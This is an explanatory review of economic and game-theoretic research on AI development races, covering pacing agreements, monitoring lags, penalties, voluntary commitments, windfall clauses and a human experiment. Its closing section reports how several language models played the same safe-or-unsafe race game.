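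The outcome also depends on how far AI is already ahead of safety work. Under the pacing plan, companies that are level with each other but above the threshold pause until safety work catches up. If that would take too long, they race forever. In the example, the longest gap they will wait out is about 0.65, which safety work would take 1.3 units of time to close. Companies that put off an agreement while they race may therefore reach a point where neither wants one.

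The speed of safety work, g, changes the cutoffs. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 everywhere above the threshold. With g = 1/2, both plans are equilibria, as before. With g = 0.05, the cutoffs rise to 0.95 and 1.9, and pacing fails because it would mean almost standing still. With g = 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and the racing plan fails. Faster safety work makes restraint easier to sustain because companies give up less speed by pacing. A lower hazard makes restraint harder to sustain. If a discovery cut the hazard from 0.9 to 0.4 and left g at 1/2, companies that had been pacing at no risk would start to race.

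### The threat of renewed racing

If the companies can see each other's progress immediately, pacing needs no special punishment. If A speeds up, B matches its speed at once, so A never gets ahead and only turns joint pacing into joint racing. In the middle regime, that leaves A worse off.

Fudenberg and Koh also study a harsher rule, like the one in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, under which both companies pace until either one races, and then both race forever. They prove that this rule sustains pacing if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α and each company, at every point, values joint pacing at least as much as joint racing. The result holds for many profit functions besides the exponential one.

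A threat deters only if the company making it would carry it out. Suppose A has broken the agreement and is racing, and B considers holding back to reduce the danger. With the constant hazard of 0.9 and g = 1/2, falling one unit of capability behind divides B's profit by e², or about 7.4. It can raise B's chance of surviving to earn that profit by a factor of at most e^(0.9/0.5), or about 6.0. B would lose more than it gained by holding back, so it races.

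That reasoning applies to a company deciding alone whether to show mercy. If the two companies are still close to the threshold after a breach, both would gain by agreeing to pace again, but a company that expects its rival to accept a fresh start has less to fear from breaking the agreement. The rule can also be too harsh, because a false alarm would set off an endless race over an innocent mistake. The model leaves out this risk because it assumes that nobody ever misreads a rival's progress.

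The threat of racing can also sustain an agreement that is less safe than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard is constant and in the middle range, and r plus the hazard is less than α, the companies can take turns: one races while the other waits, then they swap, and any departure sets off a permanent race. Both earn more this way than by pacing, but they accept a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid. The numbers in the example don't meet this condition, but companies that can enforce an agreement between themselves may choose one that suits them better than it suits the public.

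### Hidden models and the monitoring lag

A developer's best model may be unreleased. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the model is invisible to the rival, earns no profit, and poses no danger.

Suppose A secretly begins to race while B paces. By the time B finds out, A has raced for L units of time and built a lead of (1 − g)L. B then punishes A by racing too. This ends the safe period, but A keeps its lead because both companies are now at top speed.

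In the middle regime, pacing is an equilibrium only if L is no longer than some limit. The proof requires the hazard to stay below (1 − g)α. The hazard in the original example rises without limit, so this calculation again uses the constant hazard of 0.9, which gives the same effective hazard. A breach is then worth about 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L) to the company that commits it, compared with 0.400 for continuing to pace.

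| Lag L | Lead that the cheat keeps | Value of a breach | Does pacing hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.345 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.377 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.395 | Yes |
| 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.400 | Just |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.410 | No |

The unit of time is arbitrary, so the limit of 0.61 doesn't translate into months, and how the limit varies with the hazard is more informative. With a hazard of 0.7 the longest workable lag is only 0.20, and with 0.95 it is 0.87. At 1.0 or above, pacing can work however long the lag is, because cheating is too dangerous for the company that cheats. Close monitoring is most valuable when the danger is serious but not overwhelming. Even then, it makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two companies that start level and expect each other to race will race however short the lag is.

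Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by revealing internal progress before release, for example through an embedded evaluator (an outside safety assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's systems). They name Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which assesses frontier models, as a candidate. The case for early disclosure may be stronger than their model implies, because a powerful model can be dangerous inside a company before anyone outside has used it.

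Faster detection doesn't always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that the danger ends once both companies have stopped. Each learns of the other's stop after a random delay. If news travels slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither can expect its rival to respond promptly if it stops. If news travels fast enough, both eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

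This temptation matters more if a company suspects that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, because a company loses little by waiting for proof. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium, because a company that stops first can then count on its rival to respond quickly.

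### Two results about information

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, companies choose repeatedly, and their agreement depends on how soon one can respond if the other breaks it. This case for transparency is compatible with the finding of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that a race can become more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. In their earlier model, teams learn who is ahead and then choose only once, so nobody can respond afterwards.

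Suppose an inspector reports that company A is one month ahead of company B. If both are about to make a final choice between testing and releasing, the report makes the situation worse, because A learns that it would lose the race if it spent two months on tests. But the report helps if the companies have agreed to advance at the same pace and were level a month ago, because B learns of the breach while there is still time to respond.

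A real disclosure rule could have both effects, but a narrower report might avoid some of the harm. To carry out its threat, B needs to know only whether A has exceeded the agreed pace. If an inspector reported only that, B would learn of any breach, but if A had complied, B would not learn how far below the limit A was.

### When waiting brings knowledge

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises for both companies at a speed neither can change. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about states competing for a military technology, each state learns for itself while it waits. A state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait or deploy the technology now. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, because the state understands it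 less well. At the highest level of knowledge, deployment carries no risk of disaster. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses (e stands for enmity), and −1 if there is a disaster.

Each state now has its own reason to wait, since it may soon be able to win safely. If states hold back, they do so because they hope to learn more before the rival deploys. They don't punish past conduct, because their plans depend only on what each of them currently knows. Trust is still a problem, however. In numerical calculations, Stafford and colleagues find a middle range of incentives in which states avoid the riskier versions only if they expect the other side to do the same.

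Being able to wait also changes which races are most dangerous. In the earlier model with public capabilities, a small lead forced the leader to cut safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind waits if enmity is moderate or its technology is poor. If enmity is high and its technology gives it a real chance, it gambles, and the leader may take more risk to finish first. If the state that is behind catches up, it can achieve the same performance with a version it understands better, so the risk falls. A close race can therefore be safer than one in which the state behind is hostile and capable enough to gamble.

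Safety research can also increase the overall risk here. In one example, with one state ahead and enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above 17% the laggard waits, and above about 20% the leader waits too. A discovery that lowers the chance from just over 17% to just under it therefore raises the overall risk, because the laggard stops waiting. Once the chance is so low that both states deploy at every stage, further improvements make them safer.

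Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. If the laggard breaks its word, it loses access to those discoveries, a milder sanction than renewed racing. But when the rewards for being first are high, the pact can prevent a race only for certain gaps between leader and laggard.

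### Outsiders, disputed thresholds and faster computers

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two companies, but an agreement can still hold with more members. *Racing to Ruin* argues that companies will stop when they can see each other perfectly, and its argument extends to any number of companies. A company outside the agreement is a bigger problem. The hazard depends on the most capable model anywhere, so if an outsider races ahead, the two companies that pace give up profits without making themselves any safer. In the middle regime, their best response is to race too.

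The companies also know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are. If A puts the threshold higher than B does, A's honest pacing will look like a breach to B, and B would then carry out its threat to race over a difference of opinion.

In the model, nobody chooses how fast safety work advances. In practice, the companies do much of that work themselves and may adjust their other plans to it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a race in which every laboratory must spend 25% of its computing power on safety. In response, they raise the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk of catastrophe still falls, to 53.6%, but the faster race cancels part of the benefit.

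The maximum speed of development is also treated as fixed, although computing power keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers the effect of that growth on a pause agreed by two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Chips and data centres accumulate during the pause, so the longer it has lasted, the faster a country that secretly resumes development can advance. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability if it resumed at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it resumed after two years of compliance.

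In Gan's example, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth once that time drops below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones this to month 32, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. These dates come from an assumed scenario and would change with its assumptions. But as long as computing power grows, a monitoring lag that is short enough when two rivals sign an agreement can later become too long, even if both have kept to it.

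## What do promises, penalties and shared gains change?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the only sanction for breaking a pacing agreement is a renewed race, which hurts both companies. But a regulator or a rival can also penalise companies that cut corners or reward those that don't. Companies can promise to be careful and punish anyone who breaks the promise, or agree in advance to share the winner's gains. Since 2019, The Anh Han of Teesside University and several co-authors have studied penalties, rewards and promises with a single model, in which companies copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best move.

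### A race among imitators

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes two companies that must each complete W steps of development. In every round, each company plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs c and moves the company forward one step. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is more than 1. The first to finish wins a prize B, and if both finish together, they split it.

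The companies also share a market worth b in each round, in proportion to their speed. With probability p_fo, an unsafe company is found out and earns nothing in that round. The payoffs for one round are:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Company plays SAFE | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c |
| Company plays UNSAFE | (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²) × b/2 |

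A company that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If it plays UNSAFE half the time, it runs half that risk.

Han and his co-authors compare three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which starts with SAFE and then copies the rival's previous move. They imagine a population of 100 companies that race in pairs. Now and then company A compares its average payoff f_A with company B's payoff f_B, and adopts B's strategy with probability

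1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

The number β measures how strongly higher earnings lead other companies to copy a strategy. If β is 0.1 and company B earns 10 more than company A, A copies B with a probability of 73%. Companies also occasionally try a strategy at random. In a large population, one strategy tends to displace another if it would earn more when half the companies used each.

### When caution is better but does not spread

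Suppose W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. This is a short race, where the prize matters far more than the market along the way. Two safe companies share 10,000 over 100 rounds, or 50 each per round. Unsafe companies finish in about 67 rounds, so the prize is worth 150 per round to one that wins alone and 75 to each of two that tie. If we ignore the market, the average payoffs per round are:

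| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company always safe | 50 | 0 |
| Company always unsafe | 150(1 − p_r) | 75(1 − p_r) |

Companies do better if all are safe than if all cut corners when 50 > 75(1 − p_r), or p_r above 0.33, where p_r is the probability that a company cutting corners loses its payoff. But safety spreads by imitation only when a safe company's total payoff against one safe rival and one unsafe rival is higher than an unsafe company's. That requires 50 + 0 > 150(1 − p_r) + 75(1 − p_r), or p_r above 0.78. The general thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the factor by which cutting corners raises payoffs before accounting for that risk (1.5 in this example).

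| Disaster probability p_r | Better for the companies | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe development | Unsafe development |
| Above 0.78 | Safe development | Safe development |

Regulation is useful in the middle range of p_r, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. At p_r = 0.6, two safe companies get 50 each and two unsafe ones get 30 each, but an unsafe company gets 60 against a safe one. With five companies in each race, the dilemma zone extends to p_r = 0.94, because one unsafe company is enough to win the prize.

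In the model, enforcing safety does harm when p_r is below 0.33, but this result depends on how the model measures welfare. It counts only the companies' payoffs and counts them per round, so the same prize is worth 1.5 times as much when they reach it 1.5 times as fast. If the companies cared only about the size of the prize, then at any p_r above zero they would do better if all were safe. Counting harm to outsiders would also lower the threshold. If the harm to the public from a disaster equalled 3.5 times what two safe companies earn together, speed would be better overall only when p_r was below 0.10.

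Being found out hardly matters in a short race, because an unsafe company loses at most 4 in that round and stays on course to win the prize. The conditional strategy doesn't help either, because a company that plays SAFE in the first round falls half a step behind an unsafe rival and never catches up. The victim of a breach therefore loses the prize, rather than a single round's payoff as in the previous section's repeated prisoner's dilemma.

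The thresholds stay the same even if a disaster also wipes out the safe rival's earnings, because that rival has already lost the prize. A high enough risk deters an unsafe company in this model because the company can keep its winnings only if it avoids disaster. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, a catastrophe that hits everyone doesn't deter racing at all.

### Long races

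If the race takes a million rounds instead of 100, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round and the market matters more. Which outcome is better for the companies then depends little on speed and strongly on the chance of being found out.

If there is no chance of being found out (p_fo = 0), the companies do better when all of them are safe, provided the risk of disaster (p_r) is above 0.5. But the conditional strategy displaces the unsafe one once p_r is above 0.25. Between these two values, the companies are more careful than is good for their profits, and Han and his co-authors conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking. If p_fo is 0.5, the always-safe strategy displaces the unsafe one even when there is no risk of disaster.

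The case for encouraging risk-taking depends heavily on the model's assumptions. A conditionally safe company that meets an unsafe rival cuts corners from the second round on, yet its risk of disaster is zero in the formulas. If a disaster hits both companies, the conditional strategy's threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the gap disappears when there is no chance of being found out.

### Penalties and rewards

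*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models penalties and rewards as changes in speed, because speed decides a short race. A safe company can give up some of its own speed to slow an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts) gives examples of penalties. Companies could refuse to share knowledge with an unsafe rival or damage its reputation so that it struggles to recruit, and an institution could shut it out of a common pool of AI research.

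The effect of a penalty depends on how much it slows each company. The table shows when a strategy of playing SAFE and punishing unsafe rivals displaces the unsafe strategy in the same short race.

| Penalty | Punisher's speed | Unsafe rival's speed | Punishers spread if p_r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| Slows both by 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Slows both by 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
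| Slows both by 1.5 | Stopped | Stopped | 0.33 |
| Slows the punisher by 0.3 and the rival by 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Any value |

In the second and third rows of penalties, the unsafe company still wins, but it takes so long that its lower payoff per round makes others less likely to copy it. A penalty can therefore work even if it slows the punisher as much as its target. In the last row, the safe company wins. A penalty that slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little makes safety spread even when p_r is below 0.33, which Han and his co-authors regard as over-regulation.

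Punishment doesn't remove unsafe companies for good. When everyone is safe, companies that never punish do just as well as those that would, so punishers may gradually disappear and the unsafe strategy can then return.

Rewards have a similar weakness. If a reward raises the recipient's speed by 3 and lowers the giver's by 1.5, companies that give rewards displace unsafe ones when p_r is above 0.44. But a safe company that accepts rewards and gives none does even better than the givers, so they soon disappear. In most of the dilemma zone, penalties reduce unsafe development at least as much as rewards do, except when a reward slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient by much more.

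Han and his co-authors recommend rewards when the risk is unknown, because rewards don't discourage speed when p_r is below 0.33. They recommend penalties when the risk is known to be high, as with new aircraft. But this advice assumes that lost speed is the main thing to avoid. If the unknown risk turns out to be in the dilemma zone, rewards will usually leave more companies cutting corners than penalties would. Rewards also make safe companies faster, which is harmless in this model but dangerous if capabilities are already ahead of safety research.

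A penalty can also fail because it covers the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts the technology for a particular use. If a regulator sets a weak minimum standard for the specialist alone, the final product can be less safe than with no rule, probably because the general-purpose developer leaves more of the safety work to the specialist.

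### Promises with and without punishment

A blanket penalty works well only if the regulator knows roughly how large p_r is. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, look for a rule that doesn't require this knowledge. Before a race, each company can promise to play SAFE, and the promise binds only if its rival makes it too. Companies that don't promise may cut corners without punishment. There are five strategies:

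| Strategy | Promises? | Plays SAFE | Punishes a broken promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | If the rival promises too | Yes |
| Lenient signer | Yes | If the rival promises too | No |
| Cheat | Yes | Never | No |
| Open risk-taker | No | Never | No |
| Safe outsider | No | Always | No |

In the short race, an enforcer that meets an open risk-taker cuts corners too, so neither gains an advantage and each gets 75(1 − p_r). Two enforcers get 50 each. Enforcers therefore spread when p_r is above 0.33, and open risk-takers spread when it is below. This is the same threshold above which safety is better for the companies, and no regulator has to calculate it.

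Cheats are harder to deal with because they promise to be safe, so an enforcer plays SAFE against them and loses the prize. If nobody punishes broken promises, companies that keep theirs displace cheats only when the risk p_r is above 0.78, and at that level safety would have spread without any promises. If punishment slows both companies by 1, the threshold falls to 0.60. If it slows the enforcer by 0.3 and the cheat by 1, enforcers displace cheats at any level of risk.

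Promises backed by punishment have two advantages over punishing all unsafe companies. First, they let open risk-takers develop quickly without a penalty when p_r is below 0.33. Second, they help in the dilemma zone even when punishment is inefficient, because cheats gain nothing from one another. A population of cheats can therefore drift towards open risk-taking, and enforcers can then take over. Han and his co-authors find similar results when an outside institution punishes broken promises.

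The scheme may be harder to apply to a larger group. The 2021 paper analyses promises only between pairs of companies. If a promise binds only when every rival joins, one company that refuses can release all the others. The rule also needs a punishment that someone will carry out. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law or contract enforces, so customers, employees or rivals would have to punish any breach.

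### Sharing the winner's gains

Penalties make cutting corners less rewarding. Companies could also make winning less important. O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) proposed a windfall clause, under which companies promise to donate a large share of any extremely high profits from AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which e stands for enmity towards a rival that wins safely.

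Let τ be the share of the winnings that the winner gives away, and let d be a company's "donation enmity", which measures how bad it thinks the donation is, from 0 (as good as winning itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause has two effects:

- It multiplies the value of winning by 1 − τd, because companies value the donations less than their own profits.
- It multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), because the winner and losers end up closer together.

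Suppose two companies have e = 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2 (so µ = 2), which both will know when the race begins. If d is 0.3, the formulas give:

| Share of winnings pledged | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 0.29 | 14% | 0.62 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0.70 |

As long as d is below about 0.42, each company gains from pledging everything, because the added safety is worth more to it than the lost profits. With five companies the race is more dangerous, and the limit rises to about 0.67. A company might then join even if it would rather see a rival win than see the profits go to charity.

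A company already far enough ahead to be completely safe has no reason to join later. A partial pledge may be enough for a leader with a smaller lead. If competition would push the leader's safety down to 0.5, and d is again 0.3, pledging 59% of the winnings restores full safety and raises the leader's payoff from 0.5 to 0.82.

Bova and his co-authors propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company gives up its winnings alone. They also argue that the promise is credible, because companies rarely want to withdraw when they learn who is ahead. But this argument covers only withdrawal during the race. Once a company has won, the donation only costs it money, and the authors acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The clause also assumes that companies can divide what they are competing for. If a company's leaders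 want control over powerful AI more than they want profit, donating the profit will do little to reduce enmity.

Companies could share discoveries instead of money. In the scenario modelled in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A limit on research that applied to all three would lengthen this to 69 months. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the same 69-month pace without a limit. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish.

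The model also supports the idea that the prize matters a great deal. Removing the contest for the prize closes 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the gap's two causes can be removed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper sets the strength of the contest to produce the racing speed it assumes. In the model, auditing safety work without limiting speed, as the White House Accord of September 2026 does, leaves the incentive to race intact.

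### Unequal companies

In the basic imitation model, every company is equally likely to race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places companies in networks, where each races and imitates only its neighbours. The results barely change when every company has four neighbours on a grid, but unsafe development becomes much less common in the dilemma zone when a few companies have many connections and most have few.

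Cimpeanu and his co-authors then made the best-connected companies always play SAFE. In short races with p_r = 0.5, a small minority of such companies greatly reduced unsafe development across the network. In long races, one such company among 1,000 was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where speed would have been better for the companies.

These results suggest that a regulator could concentrate on a few influential companies, but they depend on how companies decide whom to copy. In the simulations, companies copy those with higher total earnings, which tend to be the ones in many races. When the researchers used average earnings per race instead, the benefit of the unequal network almost disappeared. Leading by example also has a limited effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. When one of its three laboratories adopts the cautious pace, the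 other two slow only part of the way.

### Where imitation misleads

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reconstructs a later version of the basic model in which conditional strategies do matter. When the maximum disaster risk is 10%, the most common strategy is to always be unsafe. At 60%, it is to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90%, to start safe and then copy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fits an evolutionary model to human players' choices. The model reproduces the direction in which high risk changed those choices, but this doesn't prove that companies behave the same way. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models still focus largely on winner-takes-all races, and leaves open how users' trust or a public scandal would change developers' incentives.

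A more basic problem is that imitation requires many companies to observe, but there are only a few frontier developers, and they plan ahead instead of just copying whoever did best last time. To see how much this matters, we can treat the short race as an ordinary game between two companies that know the payoffs.

| Disaster probability p_r | Game between two companies | What spreads by imitation |
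|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Both prefer that both be unsafe | Unsafe development |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe development |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Assurance game | Unsafe development |
| Above 0.78 | Assurance game | Safe development |

Below 0.67, both approaches predict corner-cutting. Between 0.67 and 0.78, two companies that trust each other can keep a safety standard that imitators would abandon. A promise with no penalty for breaking it may therefore be more useful than the imitation model implies.

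Above 0.78, the imitation model may be too optimistic. Two companies that expect each other to cut corners will both do so, because a safe company gets nothing against an unsafe one. A large population can move away from this outcome if a few companies happen to try SAFE, do well against each other and attract imitators. Three or four companies in a single race have no other races to learn from, and a large enough disaster would leave them no chance to try again.

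## How do people behave in experimental AI races?

The models so far assume that companies either calculate their best move or copy whoever is doing well, but people may do neither. Elias Fernández Domingos of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and The Anh Han paid people to play a simple AI race online, and published the results in 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the work.

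### The game

Each participant played a company racing against one anonymous stranger. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move advanced the company 1 step, and an Unsafe move advanced it 1.5 steps. The players also earned 1 point each if both played Safe and 2 points each if both played Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player earned 0.6.

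From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew when it would end. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

A player who won or tied after making Unsafe moves could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

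We can work out what each player would expect to earn if both stuck to one kind of move throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, both players do slightly better if both are Unsafe. At 60% and 90%, the choice between these two plans is an assurance game. At 60%, a player should stay Safe if the rival is more than about 68% likely to do the same, while at 90% a 3% likelihood is enough.

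But players could also mix their moves, and a lead of half a step was enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move carries a risk of only 10% even when the maximum risk is 90%, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to 99. A little corner-cutting therefore greatly increased expected earnings at every level of risk, as long as the rival didn't respond.

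### More risk did not make people safer

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general attitude to risk to predict how that person played.

After the first round, participants played Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% of the time in the 90% group. With samples of this size, the data are compatible with a true difference of roughly six percentage points in either direction, so a small effect is possible but a large one is unlikely. At its main setting, the imitation model from the previous section predicts 98% Unsafe play in the 60% group and 2% in the 90% group, far from what people did. Only a version with much more random behaviour comes close.

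Before the race, the researchers measured each participant's attitude to risk by having them choose one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. *Humans Are More Diverse*, which reanalyses the same data, reports almost no correlation (−0.015) between this choice and Unsafe play.

The 10% group played Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time, but this comparison is weaker than it looks. Fernández Domingos and Han added the group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their model predicted. More of its members were also South African (69%, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group). When the researchers adjusted for nationality, other traits, and the influence of paired players on each other, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

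### People responded to their rivals

The data supported neither prediction, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Such a search can find patterns that are due to chance, so its results need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to play Unsafe when their rival had just done so. Among players who had themselves just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe (logistic regression coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A player who would otherwise have been equally likely to choose either move would then choose Unsafe about 65% of the time. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimated odds were 2.7 times as high, though the difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

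The effect is smaller in the preregistered regression, which allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play throughout. The coefficient there is 0.282 (p = 0.057), which multiplies the odds by 1.3. Some of the apparent response to the last move may therefore reflect pairs that had settled into a habit.

Players who opened with an Unsafe move also tended to play Unsafe later, but this association falls just short of statistical significance once the regression includes the full history of the race. Together, all these factors explain little of what people did. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that a program trained to predict each player's next move from the state of the race scored 54% on an accuracy measure where guessing scores 50%.

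We would expect players in an assurance game to respond to their rival's last move, because an Unsafe move gives them reason to expect another. We would also expect this from people who retaliate or imitate. The data can't separate these motives, although they matter for policy. A company that cuts corners because it expects its rival to do so may stop if an inspector reassures it, but a company that wants revenge may not.

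### Did falling behind make people reckless?

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of a player's position depends on what both players had just done, and adding up the coefficients that Fernández Domingos and Han report gives four different estimates of it.

| Player's own last move | Rival's last move | Each step ahead multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe by |
|---|---|---|
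| Safe | Safe | 0.74 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.92 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 1.19 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 1.23 |

After a round in which both players had played Safe, players who were ahead were less likely to play Unsafe, and players who were behind were more likely to. The paper's title is based on this result, which is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out the player's opening move. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimates are in the opposite direction. The evidence that a player's own last move changes the effect of being ahead or behind is stronger (p = 0.011) than the evidence for a fear of falling behind.

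One possible reason for the reversal is that Unsafe moves are faster, so people who often play Unsafe get ahead. The players in front then include many who would have played Unsafe anyway. Winners did play Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. An experimenter would have to assign the lead at random to separate the effect of being behind from the habits that put a player there.

The rules also gave a player who was behind unusually little to lose by playing Unsafe. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who stayed behind kept the extra points from Unsafe moves without any risk. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, by contrast, a disaster harms every team. The experiment had no shared disaster and no harm to outsiders.

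The participants were also very unlike AI companies. They were members of the public with an average age of 28, recruited through a website, and they made quick decisions for a few pounds. They had no employees who might object, no customers to lose and no regulator. Companies might be more careful because they have more to lose, or less careful because the prize is so much larger.

### A race without agreements

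The instructions gave players no way to talk, make promises or punish a rival. Each player could see the other's past moves, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. A player who wanted both to play Safe could only play Safe and hope the other would understand and do the same.

The experiment therefore shows what people do without an agreement, but not whether they would have kept one. For players who stick to one kind of move, the payoffs suggest that a promise would matter most at a maximum risk of 60%, where staying Safe takes a lot of trust.

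A promise would be hardest to keep late in the race. From the fifth round on, there is a 20% chance the race will end before the rival can respond to an Unsafe move. This one-round monitoring lag gives even a player who has always been Safe a reason to cheat. A binding agreement would remove the temptation, but a non-binding one would depend on the players' honesty. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitments, monitoring and a coordinated slowdown among the changes that future experiments should test. Running the same race with and without a chance to make promises would show how much promises change the way people play.

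### Language models in the same race

In 2026 a group that included both Fernández Domingos and Han ran the race again with AI language models as the players. *Humans Are More Diverse* compares 60 players from each of seven models with 340 people. Over the first five rounds, they played Unsafe this often:

| Players | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
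| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but individual people varied much more than most models' players did. The researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found people in all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would choose, but it was almost no help in predicting GPT-5-nano's choices.

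Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. According to the payoff table above, these are the better choices when both players must do the same thing. The model may not have worked this out, since a language model can produce a sensible-looking move without understanding the game.

The researchers therefore asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 685 questions to test whether it understood the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always gave the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race from its history only 37% of the time, updated that state correctly after a new move 22% of the time, and calculated expected earnings correctly 17% of the time. A player that makes these mistakes can't meaningfully weigh speed against risk, whichever move it chooses.

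This audit covered only Qwen, which isn't one of the seven models compared with people. The larger models may understand the race much better, but the audit didn't test them. Their rates of Unsafe play therefore show only how they played under one set of instructions, and we can't infer from these rates that one model cares more about safety than another.

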